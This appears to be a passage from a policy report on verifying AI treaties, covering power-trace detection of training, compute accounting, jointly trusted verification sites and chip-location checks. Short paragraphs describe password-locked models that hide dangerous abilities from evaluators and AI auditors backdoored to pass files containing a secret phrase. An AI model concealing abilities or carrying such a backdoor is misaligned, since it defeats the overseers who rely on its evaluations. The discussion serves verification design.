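The last column is higher than the first would suggest because a training run lasts far longer than one five-minute recording. A day has 288 recordings, so a compliant site would set off about three false alarms daily if each were tested separately. Kimpson and colleagues instead pool the evidence across recordings with a betting test like the one Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues used on inference replays. This limits the risk of ever raising a false alarm to about one in a thousand. For 25 of the 200 simulated runs under the second version, however, the evidence did not grow on average, so the test would probably never have exposed them, however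 long it ran.

These results depend on how well the simulation matches a real data centre. The training half of the model is based on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues designed the inference half themselves and have not checked it against real power traces. Nobody has yet measured the overhead of disguising training at frontier scale, where it could be higher or lower.

The tracker also looks only for synchronous training, in which all the chips work in step, and only within a certain range of speeds. Reinforcement learning may also be harder to detect, since much of it is inference. Batteries between the chips and the meter could flatten the signal, and some operators may install them anyway to protect the grid. The Verifier could then place a second meter between the batteries and the chips.

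Harmless loads can have the same rhythm as training, such as scientific programs that repeat a fixed loop, some bulk inference jobs, and the circuits that regulate a chip's power. A detection is therefore a reason to investigate rather than proof of a violation. The tracker will also detect any small training runs the treaty allows, and its score doesn't show how large a run is.

### Comparing the current with the declared work

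A Verifier could check whether the chip's current matches the work the Prover declared, which avoids the need to define what training looks like. Scher and Thiergart had suggested recording the signatures of permitted jobs on the Prover's own chips and investigating any departure from them. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this in November with 23.4 hours of current measurements from one H200.

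The detector learned only from recordings of declared inference and of the idle chip, but it flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. Less than half an hour of that work was inference, so the true rate during inference could be as high as six false alarms an hour.

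The method depends on good reference recordings. Kimpson found that they should span several days, because a detector given a short reference from one day wrongly flagged 29 per cent of the same kind of inference on other days. If inspectors leave out a permitted job, the alarm usually sounds almost constantly while that job runs, which reveals the mistake. Contaminated recordings are more dangerous. A detector whose reference material contained 7 per cent training missed all other training of the same kind and gave no sign of a fault. The Verifier therefore has to supervise the recording and then test the detector on known training. Ensuring that the reference is genuine resembles the initialization problem in warhead verification but looks easier, because a Verifier with temporary access to the code can watch the reference job run.

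Kimpson also tried Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers on these recordings, which came from the same model of chip. The version trained to recognise disguises labelled all of the permitted prompt-reading work as training. The version without that training mislabelled little of it but missed one of the hidden training runs entirely. High accuracy on one collection of recordings evidently does not ensure similar accuracy on another. The signature method avoids this problem, but it flags any undeclared work, however innocent, so a treaty that used it would have to require the Prover to declare everything. Kimpson tested only one small model, and a commercial data centre runs a far greater variety of jobs.

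### Compute accounting

Classification may miss a hidden job that is small or well disguised. Compute accounting limits how large such a job could be. In the simplest version, a Verifier would reason as follows about a site with 10,000 H100s over 30 days:

1. The site has 10,000 × 720 hours, or 7.2 million chip-hours, available.
2. The Verifier confirms the declared jobs by re-running samples of them, and calculates that they needed 6.9 million chip-hours.
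3. That leaves 0.3 million chip-hours, or 1.08 × 10⁹ chip-seconds, unexplained.
4. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, the unexplained time could supply about 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP.

Bandwidth limits could make such leftover time harder to combine across sites, but three months of it at this site alone would exceed the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty.

The hard part is the second step. The Verifier can work out how many operations the declared jobs contained, but has to estimate how fast the chips performed them:

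chip-hours explained = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per hour × utilisation).

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful work. The rate of 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second assumes 40 per cent utilisation, at which 6.9 million chip-hours correspond to the declared 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the Prover's engineers actually achieved 44 per cent, the declared jobs took only 6.27 million chip-hours. The spare time then triples to 0.93 million chip-hours, enough for a hidden run of 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the original rate.

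The Verifier could guard against this by assuming 44 per cent from the start. But an honest Prover whose chips reach only 40 per cent could not then explain 0.93 million chip-hours and would look guilty. Baker and colleagues suggest giving such a Prover technical help to reach the expected efficiency, possibly with compensation.

Reported utilisation ranges from below 1 per cent to about 90 per cent, depending on the job, the hardware and the software. The Verifier can narrow this range by looking at similar jobs or modelling the particular one, though some variation remains. For example, Meta's throughput when training Llama 3 varied by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day because of temperature changes. The Verifier must also make sure that the declared jobs don't contain duplicated or useless computation, which would account for chip time that those jobs didn't actually use.

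The acceptable margin shrinks as sites grow. A hidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours at the rate above. That is almost 10 per cent of the chip-hours available in a month at a site with 10,000 chips, but less than 1 per cent at a site with 100,000.

### How well energy limits the total

Baker and colleagues proposed two other versions of compute accounting. One matches each period of chip time to the physical signature of a declared job, much as Kimpson's detector does. The other estimates the total number of operations from the energy used. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses measurements from Nvidia A100s to calculate how well the energy version could work against a Prover who tries to defeat it.

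The difficulty is that an operation has no fixed energy price. On the A100, the cost varied about 13-fold with the number format (how many bits the chip uses for each number) and nearly twofold with the values being multiplied. The power that a chip draws for purposes other than arithmetic, called overhead, also varies. If the declared job could honestly have used more energy than it did, the Verifier can't rule out that the difference paid for something else. The largest amount of hidden work that fits within the energy budget is

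[(r₁ − r₀) × declared operations + overhead uncertainty] ÷ r_h,

where r₁ and r₀ are the highest and lowest energy costs of a declared operation, and r_h is the lowest cost of a hidden one. For declared work in a 16-bit format, Kimpson and colleagues measured r₁ as 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and r₀ as 1.10. They put r_h at 0.51. When declared work fills 42 per cent of the chip's capacity, the first term comes to 0.42 × 1.09 ÷ 0.51, or about 90 per cent of capacity, and the overhead adds 26. The Verifier can't exclude hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the chip's capacity. The figure can exceed 100 because the hidden work might use a simpler number format that runs twice as fast.

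That is a worst case, and no real schedule may be able to reach it. In an actual test, Kimpson and colleagues hid work worth 41 per cent of capacity without exceeding the energy that honest work could have used. A power meter on its own therefore says little about how much computing took place. More information helps a great deal:

| What the Verifier knows or assumes, each line adding to the last | Hidden work not excluded, as a share of capacity |
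|---|---|
| Total energy, and the number format of the declared work | 116% |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it | 34% |
| Any hidden work costs at least as much energy as the AI workloads tested | 7.1% |
| The chip was active throughout, which narrows the overhead | 5.9% |

The second line requires the Verifier to know the clock speed the Prover's chips ran at. No deployable method provides this yet, though an antenna beside the rack might be able to pick it up. Without the clock speed, re-running the work leaves the figure at about 100 per cent. The third line is an assumption about the adversary that a Verifier could not measure, and it is based on tests of one type of AI workload.

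Even 5.9 per cent is a lot at a large site. If the same share applied to 10,000 H100s, it would allow about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP a month at peak speed. Kimpson and colleagues calculate the limit for only one chip. The limit for a whole facility could be looser, because the Prover can choose how to divide the declared work among the chips.

### Whether the earlier doubts still hold

Scher and Thiergart's doubt about classification now looks too strong for ordinary synchronous training. In the 2026 tests, the most effective disguises usually made training substantially more expensive. But even costs that would ruin a company may not deter a state. A state prepared to spend billions of dollars on evasion could afford to nearly double the computation for one run.

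The extra compute needed to disguise training still helps the Verifier, because it makes compute accounting more effective. If disguise requires 93 per cent more compute, the 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP in the example above yields a model no better than one trained openly with 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Power monitoring and compute accounting are therefore more useful together than their separate results suggest, provided that the overhead measured on a very small model also holds for large ones.

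Baker and colleagues' objection that classification is too coarse still applies because none of the detectors identifies what a model is learning or whether a permitted run has grown too large. Of the research problems they listed for this layer, building suitable sensors has advanced the most. A commercial current probe was enough for the tests on single chips, and the simulated meter needed only two readings a second. Predicting how efficiently a job should run and how much power it should draw remains much less developed.

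The adversaries in these experiments were also a few researchers with a limited set of disguises, and some had helped write the lists. Baker co-wrote both papers with Kimpson and Graham, and Kulp co-wrote the September study. A team with no stake in the method and several months to defeat it would test it better. The other missing experiment is to put an external meter on a real cluster during training, which Kimpson and colleagues plan to do but don't yet have the hardware for.

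## Protecting weights and trade secrets in a jointly trusted data centre

Power readings reveal few secrets, but they can't show what a model is learning. To find that out, a Verifier has to test the training data, the code and the weights. If the Verifier is a rival, enough access to convince it would also let it copy these files. It would then have the finished model and, from the code, the methods for building the next one.

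Harack and colleagues think the severity of this conflict depends on how sensitive the information is, how much a check reveals beyond what the treaty covers, and how much the rival's spies already know. A check that revealed only whether the Prover had complied would expose none of its secrets, however sensitive the files. Inspectors have rarely had such a check. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol partly because inspectors would have had to examine civilian biotechnology companies and might have learned their trade secrets.

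### Two data centres

In the design that Harack and colleagues proposed in 2025, the Prover trains and runs its models in its own data centre, where extra equipment produces hashes of the code and data the chips use. When the Verifier wants to check something, the files matching those hashes go to a second data centre that both sides trust, ideally in a neutral country. Computers there test the files, release a verdict and erase everything.

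The hashes can come from confidential computing, which some AI chips already offer, or from new devices on the network cables. A device that only hashes traffic can be simple enough for the two sides to build together in an older chip factory. Harack and colleagues think such devices might take as little as several months of focused work, whereas new features in AI chips would take years to spread. Cankaya and colleagues' gateway is a later, more detailed design for such a device.

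With the network devices in place, only the mutually trusted site strictly needs confidential computing. This helps a lot because the two sides can guard a few hundred chips in one building far more closely than hundreds of thousands in the Prover's data centres.

### One training run, from commitment to verdict

Suppose again that a treaty bans training large models on data about engineering viruses, and that a state declares a large chemistry model. The check would go roughly like this:

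1. Inspectors from both sides examine the equipment in the Prover's data centre and install sensors that would detect later changes.
2. The Prover writes a training plan, which contains the data, the code, the settings, and the source of the random starting weights. It gives the Verifier a hash of the plan.
3. During training, the devices hash the files that enter and leave each group of chips, including checkpoints. The Verifier receives the hashes and the Prover keeps the files.
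4. The Verifier chooses which parts of the run to check. The Prover encrypts those files so that only one particular machine at the mutually trusted site can read them, and sends them there.
5. The machine hashes the files and compares the results with the hashes the Verifier already holds, which exposes any substitution.
6. Each side reviews the code that the other wants to run. The Verifier may hide the content of its tests, such as the list of virus sequences it is looking for.
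7. The machine searches the data for banned material, re-runs the chosen segments to confirm that the declared data produced the weights, and tests the finished model.
8. Both sides receive the verdict, and the machine erases the files.

This procedure can expose a forbidden model only after the Prover has it. Harack and colleagues describe two ways to act sooner. The Prover's chips could stay locked until the training plan passes its tests, or special hardware could encrypt the finished model with a key from each side, so that the Prover can't use it until the Verifier is satisfied and hands over its key. They think the wait would usefully push the Prover to clear up discrepancies. But a Verifier could also delay a compliant rival's model for months by claiming to have found discrepancies.

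A cautious Prover might want a long delay before it shows anyone its files. The hashes allow this because they fix the record at once. A treaty could begin with long delays and shorten them as trust grows, though in the early years a violator would have more time to use its model before being caught.

### How much a verdict gives away

A pass-or-fail verdict carries one bit of information. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each, contains 8 × 10¹² bits. If the data centre issued a verdict every second and each one leaked one bit of the weights, copying the model would take about 250,000 years.

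More detailed answers leak information faster. A set of k yes-or-no answers has 2ᵏ possible outcomes, so it can carry k bits. A test score between 0 and 1,000 carries about 10 bits, and a report with 1,000 such scores carries about 10,000. If a verdict might arrive at any second of the day, a dishonest test program could leak another 16 bits by choosing when to send it, so the site should publish verdicts on a fixed schedule. These amounts are negligible next to the 8 × 10¹² bits in the weights, so the weights are safe as long as only verdicts get out.

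But many valuable secrets are far smaller than a set of weights. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one item from a million. Harack and colleagues give the example of a Verifier that tests whether a military model recognises a particular camouflage pattern. A single answer would reveal a weakness in the Prover's army. A series of questions about whether the training code contains particular techniques could also gradually reveal how the Prover builds its models. The two sides therefore have to limit what the Verifier can test for, as well as how much the tests report.

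The Verifier may hide the content of its tests so that the Prover can't train its model to pass them, but then the Prover doesn't know what the tests are really looking for. Harack and colleagues call this the "Who watches the watchers?" problem and offer only partial answers. Experts from neutral states could examine the hidden material. The Prover could replace it with public examples of the declared kind and check whether the test still behaves as described. The Prover could also refuse a suspicious test, although a state that kept refusing reasonable ones would look guilty.

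Verdicts also give the Prover information. A cheating Prover learns from each pass that its disguise worked, so it will gradually learn how to beat hidden tests that the Verifier keeps reusing.

### Programs, people and AI auditors

Fixed test programs are the easiest checkers for a Prover to accept, because both sides can read the code and wipe the machine afterwards. But the Verifier has to trust that the programmers anticipated any trick the Prover uses, such as a new way of recoding the virus sequences.

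Human assessors may notice things the programmers missed, but their memories can't be erased. Harack and colleagues would therefore show them only material that the Prover had agreed to, and let them send out one bit per judgement, perhaps by raising a flag that observers could see from far outside the building. The assessors might then be barred from working for governments or AI companies for several years. In the extreme case, they would live in isolation for years, much like the resident inspectors Scher and Thiergart proposed. Harack and colleagues think this would usually be unworkable, but would reserve it for a dispute that might otherwise end the treaty.

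Milder arrangements already exist at Microsoft and Huawei, which let governments examine their source code in tightly controlled rooms. Human assessors are more useful for some files than others. They can read a short plan for how a company will use a model, but they can't read petabytes of training data and may add little to what the software finds in it.

An AI auditor could in principle read all the data and investigate anything odd, after which the operators would wipe the machine to erase its memory. Harack and colleagues include AI systems among the tools a Verifier might bring, and MIRI thinks sufficiently capable ones could evaluate models without leaking sensitive data.

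Wiping the auditor protects the Prover's files, but it doesn't make the verdict trustworthy. Whoever trained the auditor could have taught it to approve any file that contains a secret phrase. The Prover could also plant text in its training data to mislead the auditor. The Verifier could bring an auditor it had trained itself, but that would make the camouflage problem worse for the Prover, which can read a test program line by line but can't tell from an AI system's weights what a "fail" depends on. If each side brought its own auditor, the two sides could call in human assessors when the auditors disagreed. Harack and colleagues suggest a similar order for automated tests in general, with people as the last resort.

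### Whether the tested model is the one in use

If a treaty requires safety tests, a Prover might submit a weak model for testing and give its customers or its army a stronger one. Comparing hashes of the two sets of weights would expose this, if the hash from the chips running the deployed model is genuine. MIRI suggests running the model in a sealed area of the chip during both testing and deployment, so the chip can confirm that the code and weights match, but this again requires a chip that can resist attacks by a state.

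Harack and colleagues outline a test that depends less on secrets inside the chip. The Verifier sends each chip a random problem that the chip can solve only by computing with the declared weights, and gives it about 50 milliseconds to answer. Loading a large model into memory takes at least several seconds, so a chip that was running something else couldn't answer in time. If the Verifier challenges every chip at once, the chips can't answer for each other. The mutually trusted data centre checks the answers later using its own copy of the weights. The Verifier doesn't know the right answers when it sends the problems, so a spy can't steal the answers in advance.

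Researchers still have to design such a problem, which must have no shortcuts and must barely interrupt the chip's normal work. A correct answer shows only that the declared weights are in memory, and a chip with enough spare memory could also hold a second model. To establish which model is serving customers, the Verifier would also have to re-run samples of the recorded traffic.

Even identical weights don't guarantee identical abilities, because a model may do much more when its owner gives it tools or more computing time per question. Harack and colleagues also worry that a Prover could link several permitted models into one large system, and they are not sure which tests would catch this.

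### What a genuine test can miss

A model may be able to do more than its test results show. Users often keep finding new abilities for months after a release, even when nobody tried to hide them. A dishonest Prover could train a model to conceal a dangerous ability from anyone who doesn't supply a password. Evaluators often try to bring out hidden abilities with a little extra training, but a good enough password lock might leave no trace of the ability for that training to strengthen.

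Harack and colleagues would look for this kind of cheating in the training method. The mutually trusted site could train small models on known data with the Prover's algorithm, then use them to estimate how capable the full-sized model should be. If the full-sized model did much worse than predicted, the Verifier would have a reason to investigate. This idea is untested, and it isn't clear that even skilled people with access to every file would find a well-made password lock.

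Evaluators are still falling behind, but MIRI thinks they might catch up if an agreement slowed AI development. Until they do, states will find it easier to verify rules about what goes into a model, such as computing power and data, than rules about what the model can do.

### Building and guarding the site

Harack and colleagues would have a neutral country or an international body run the site, while both sides inspected and monitored it. Nothing would go in or out unless both agreed. The host country could still seize the building, so each side might keep the right to wipe or destroy every device with memory. The Prover would lose little if the devices were wiped or destroyed, because it would still have the original files. Using several sites in different countries would make it harder for any host to win concessions by threatening to close its site.

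Keeping spies out is harder. According to Harack and colleagues, nobody in 2025 believed that any civilian AI data centre could withstand a serious attack by a state with strong hacking abilities, and reaching that level would take years of intense effort. Joint monitoring adds to the difficulty because the sensors that watch for tampering need to transmit their readings. Cutting every connection to the outside world would make the secrets safer but would also block those readings. If the sensors stay connected, both sides have to make sure that they transmit nothing else.

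Harack and colleagues call the feasibility of such a site a major crux for AI verification and admit that it isn't yet clear. They estimate that a crash programme could make a few important data centres verifiable in about a year and that wider coverage would take one to three years. These estimates look optimistic given what they write about security, though a small site that only runs tests should be easier to protect than a commercial data centre. Some of the software exists, and they cite work that the organisation OpenMined published in December 2024 on evaluating AI models inside sealed areas of a chip.

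As with the gateway, the Prover would store most of the sensitive records itself. A treaty would need a rule for missing records, because otherwise a violator could claim a disk had failed whenever the Verifier asked for an incriminating file.

### How much a small cluster can re-run

The site also needs enough computing power to repeat parts of a frontier training run. Training software commonly stores about 16 bytes per weight, so a checkpoint of a trillion-weight model is about 16 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the site would need at least 200 of them to hold the checkpoint. If each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, 200 would perform 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second.

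If 1 per cent of the segments in the transcript are false, the Verifier again needs about 230 random checks for a 90 per cent chance of detection. How long this takes depends on how long the segments are, and so on how often the Prover saved a checkpoint. For a run of 10²⁵ FLOP:

| Checkpoints saved | Storage needed | Time to re-run 230 segments |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16 petabytes | 11 months |
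| 10,000 | 160 petabytes | 33 days |
| 100,000 | 1,600 petabytes | 3.3 days |

At the disk prices implied by Cankaya and colleagues' estimate, the storage in the middle row would cost about €3 million, so a small cluster could check a run of this size. The cluster would have to process batches one after another that thousands of chips originally processed in parallel, and add the results in the original order to reproduce the rounding. Several petabytes of checkpoints would also have to be moved to the site.

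For a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the 33 days would become nine years. The Prover could save checkpoints more often, but eventually the site would need thousands of chips, which would make it more expensive and harder to guard.

States could avoid this by doing the training itself in a large data centre that they all trust. The files would then never have to leave the building, and inspectors would have fewer sites to watch. A state that quit the treaty would also risk losing the chips it had placed there, which gives it a reason to stay. Harack and colleagues suggest that rival states could move their computing power to neutral ground gradually and in step with each other. Few great powers would agree to this early on, since it means putting some of their most valuable equipment where they can't defend it.

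### Where the approach stops working

This design is poorly suited to rules that depend on events outside the data centre. If a model uses the internet as it works, the recorded files don't contain everything that influenced it, and the Prover can use the connection to move data in and out. Harack and colleagues think this problem may have no solution. It has become more important as AI agents have spread. Context also matters, because a request to find flaws in software looks the same whether it comes from the software's defenders or from attackers.

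Armed forces also don't want a rival to know where their chips are. Harack and colleagues offer a speculative answer, which is to build small data centres into shipping containers. Both sides would inspect a container at a shared facility, and the army would then move it to a secret place, from which it would keep sending evidence that nobody had opened it. That evidence could give away the location, because a Verifier might set off an electromagnetic pulse or a small earthquake and note when each container's sensors registered it. Shielding and less precise sensors would help, but the army would still have to bring the container back for inspection whenever it needed to repair a chip.

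AI in mobile weapons is the hardest case that Harack and colleagues consider. An inspector could examine a drone to confirm that its AI can't fire the weapon, or that its computer is too weak for full autonomy. But armies are unlikely to allow this, because almost any detail of a weapon's design could help an enemy defeat it. The owner could also get around the inspection by having a remote computer send the order to fire, although the drone would then need a radio link, which an enemy can jam.

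Even if inspectors confirm which model a weapon carries, its owner can install different software after they leave. Harack and colleagues imagine hardware that would encrypt the approved model and still let inspectors confirm its hash, perhaps even from wreckage. They think this might be possible after several years of focused effort. A stricter version would permanently tie one model to one device, but armies update their software too often to accept that.

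The remaining option is to check how a state has used its weapons. Each weapon would record its actions and commit to the records with hashes, and the records would be examined later at a neutral site, possibly after the war. This needs little new technology, but programmers would have to turn the laws of war into automatic tests. Human reviewers could judge the records instead, but they would learn about the state's operations and equipment. Weapons that operate alone for months might also lack the storage for full records. Meanwhile, diplomats have been moving towards softer measures, under which each state interprets the rules for its own weapons and other states see very little of how it applies them.

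## Finding undeclared chips and data centres

A jointly trusted data centre can only test files from chips that the Verifier knows about, so the Verifier needs other ways to find hidden ones. Wasil and colleagues collected ten methods that could expose a secret data centre, or the training inside it, and sorted them by whose cooperation each one needs:

| What the methods need | Methods | Ways to evade them |
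|---|---|---|
| No consent from the suspect state | Satellite and aerial images, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence | Build underground, pump the heat into a lake, put the data centre inside a power plant, buy through shell companies, use older or home-made chips |
| The suspect state's consent | Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers | Hide hardware or code, falsify logs, move the work to an organisation not registered as a developer |
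| Rules on how chips are made | Chips that report their location, chips that report forbidden uses | Alter the chip or its firmware, fake the location |

The methods in the first row matter most for hidden sites, because a state with a secret data centre has no reason to help anyone find it. Customs data has already helped to trace AI chips. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records, South-East Asian trade data and company records to identify three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China, including purchases by universities and shipments through South-East Asia. But this kind of research depends on chips crossing borders, so it would reveal much less about a state that makes its own.

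### Satellites and electricity records

A data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat is usually visible from above. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory worked out how this clue fades as sites get smaller. The last column below adds how much training each site could do in 90 days at 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second per chip:

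| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling | Training in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, unusual on a building this small | 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP |

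Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones. A site at this limit could complete a training run three times the size of the largest runs of 2024 in one season.

The 10-megawatt figure comes from a program that classifies satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below, the largest of which drew 3.2 megawatts. The program's limit could therefore be anywhere between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure is based on one analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

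Electricity use is a second clue, because a data centre's demand stays nearly flat while most commercial buildings use much less power at night. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a Verifier could measure activity on the grid with its own devices or obtain the grid's data through espionage. A large, steady, unexplained load would be enough to justify a closer look. The Verifier would not need to know how much computing the electricity powered, which is hard to establish even with a meter on the chip.

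But other businesses have steady loads too, including cold stores, telephone exchanges and cryptocurrency mines. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, the largest with a capacity of up to 500 megawatts. A state could call its data centre a cryptocurrency mine, and the electricity records would be consistent with that claim. A data centre drawing 0.1 megawatts would be one of millions of similar commercial customers.

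These limits assume the state isn't trying to hide the site. If it is, Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could fully rule out a hidden data centre of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they expect the larger one to be hard to hide. They say researchers have hardly studied deliberate concealment, so this range is very uncertain.

### Routine and challenge inspections

Someone has to look inside a building to confirm whether an unexplained cooling tower serves an undeclared data centre. Arms control treaties provide for three kinds of on-site inspection. In routine inspections, the two sides agree on a number of visits to declared sites. New START allowed each side 18 a year. The earlier START I also allowed continuous monitoring, in which inspectors were permanently present at certain facilities. In a challenge inspection, which the Chemical Weapons Convention permits, the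 Verifier can demand access at short notice because it suspects a violation.

Routine inspectors check serial numbers and look for tampering only at declared sites. A challenge inspection can cover a site that the Prover did not declare, but inspectors need a lead from another source. They must also arrive before the chips are moved, which is difficult because a container with 100 chips could be on a lorry within hours.

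A host can also fake what inspectors see. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server company Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), the group allegedly put manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers on non-working replica servers and showed them to inspectors in place of servers already in China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the identity of everyone they meet and make sure the equipment runs. A stronger test is to have the chip sign a message with its secret key, which a non-working replica can't do.

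### Following chips from the factory

The later lists rely less on searching for buildings, because a state can put a data centre almost anywhere but can get advanced chips from very few places. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. A secret factory for frontier AI chips would need these machines, and Koopmanschap and Barten consider such a factory infeasible today because it would have to be so large and complex.

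Inspectors would first use each factory's floor area and number of lithography machines to estimate how many chips it can make. They would then give every chip a unique identifier and follow it through testing, packaging and installation. A registry would record who owns each chip and where it is, and owners would have to report any sale or move. If the parties couldn't track a factory's output, they could require the factory to stop production.

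Koopmanschap and Barten divide the whole task of controlling chips into three sub-problems:

- preventing escape: chips in monitored data centres must not do forbidden work
- preventing uncontrolled acquisition: every new chip must go to a monitored data centre
- detecting hidden capacity: the Verifier must find the existing chips that nobody declared

They expect the last of these to fail first, because a hidden site gets harder to find as it shrinks. For the other two, catching smaller violations mainly costs more, because the rules have to cover more sites and owners. Factory tracking would at least stop hidden chip stocks from growing, so the Verifier would mainly have to search for them once, when the agreement starts.

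They stop short of concluding that researchers should concentrate on detection, because progress there may be harder. Their argument also assumes that the other two sub-problems have solutions that work between rivals. They do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. The difficulties with chip security and network taps also suggest that preventing escape is far from solved.

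### Locating a chip by its response time

A registry records where a chip is supposed to be. To check this without a visit, the Verifier can use the time the chip takes to answer a message:

1. A landmark server at a known location sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and notes the round-trip time, t.

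Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, and the message has to go both ways, so the distance d to the chip satisfies

d ≤ 200,000 × t ÷ 2.

If a round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. If the server is in Singapore, the chip can't be in mainland China, which is almost 2,000 kilometres away at its nearest point.

The chip may be much closer than the limit, because indirect routes and busy equipment slow the reply. Adding delay therefore doesn't help a smuggler pass off a distant chip as a near one. Avellar and Grunewald warn that unusually fast private links could make a chip seem to be somewhere else. This is a weakness in systems that estimate location from typical internet delays, but no link can carry a signal faster than light. Because radio signals travel at nearly the speed of light, a cautious Verifier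 would use that speed in the formula and get a limit of 1,500 kilometres.

The check depends on the secret key existing only inside the chip. If the owner extracts the key, as researchers have done with server processors, a cheap computer near the landmark server can answer in the chip's place while the chip trains a model on another continent. The Verifier also has to trust the landmark servers, because anyone who controls one can falsify the times.

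*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, judged the method harder to fool than GPS, though much less precise. Avellar and Grunewald cite low cost estimates of under $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. But a chip can respond only when it is switched on and connected, so the method can't detect a diversion during shipping, and it wouldn't work at all in a military data centre cut off from the internet.

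Precision matters more for a treaty than for export controls. Location verification is accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to a CSET estimate in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to show that a chip hasn't left Malaysia. But a circle with that radius covers about 3,200 square kilometres, so a chip in a secret data centre across town from the declared one would pass the check.

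### Which checks states could use now

Avellar and Grunewald looked for checks that the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, could put into use within about a year. They rated six ways to confirm a chip's location:

| Check | Maturity | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing a sample of chips through shipping documents | Relatively established | Low | Low |
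| On-site inspection | Established | High | High |
| Fixed cameras | Relatively established | Medium | Moderate, during set-up |
| Live video tour directed by an auditor | Relatively established | Medium | Moderate |
| Random return requests | New | High | Moderate |
| Response delay | New | High | Low |

To make a random return request, the bureau would pick a serial number from a registry and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a nearby US embassy or consulate. By the sampling formula, if 10,000 of ten million chips had gone missing, about 2,300 requests would have a 90 per cent chance of selecting at least one missing chip. The requests should cause little disruption, since data centres already replace failed chips.

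CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, also from September 2026, is less favourable to several of these methods. CSET required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and found that only physical inspections and response-delay checks qualified. It rejected video and mail-in inspections as not secure enough. Mail-in inspections are close to the return requests described by Avellar and Grunewald, who acknowledge that an owner could move a serial number to another chip or send in a replica.

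CSET also compared costs. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that the team had simulated more than 10 million scenarios and that physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than response-delay checks did. CSET still warns that the delay method has serious shortcomings and recommends inspections to follow up the leads it produces.

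Both groups were thinking mainly of smugglers. Avellar and Grunewald hope that export controls will serve as a test for later treaties, but a treaty changes what some of the checks can prove. A short deadline helps show that a chip never left the country, but not which building it came from, since a state could remove it from a secret data centre and deliver it the same day. Of the checks in the table that Avellar and Grunewald rate as highly effective, only the on-site inspection can connect a chip to a particular building.

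### American law and Nvidia's software

The United States may soon require some form of location check for exported AI chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026. In mid-November, Congress was still negotiating whether to include it in the annual defence bill, with the final text expected in December. The R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* objects that using the defence bill is inhibiting debate about the measure.

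The bill would not necessarily require the response-delay method. The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism, and accepts several kinds, including inspections. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be random or at short notice. If owners can predict a visit, they can prepare for it. Rehman has no legal training, but the point matches nuclear inspectors' experience.

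In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said that Nvidia's staff had privately told him tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm this.

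On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its location software, Fleet Intelligence, which had previously been optional (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Neoclouds are cloud companies that specialise in AI chips. Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement, according to Voltgrid News. A small program on the customer's server collects data about the chips, and the system combines this data with response times to estimate where the chips are. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* reports that the system covers more than 100,000 chips.

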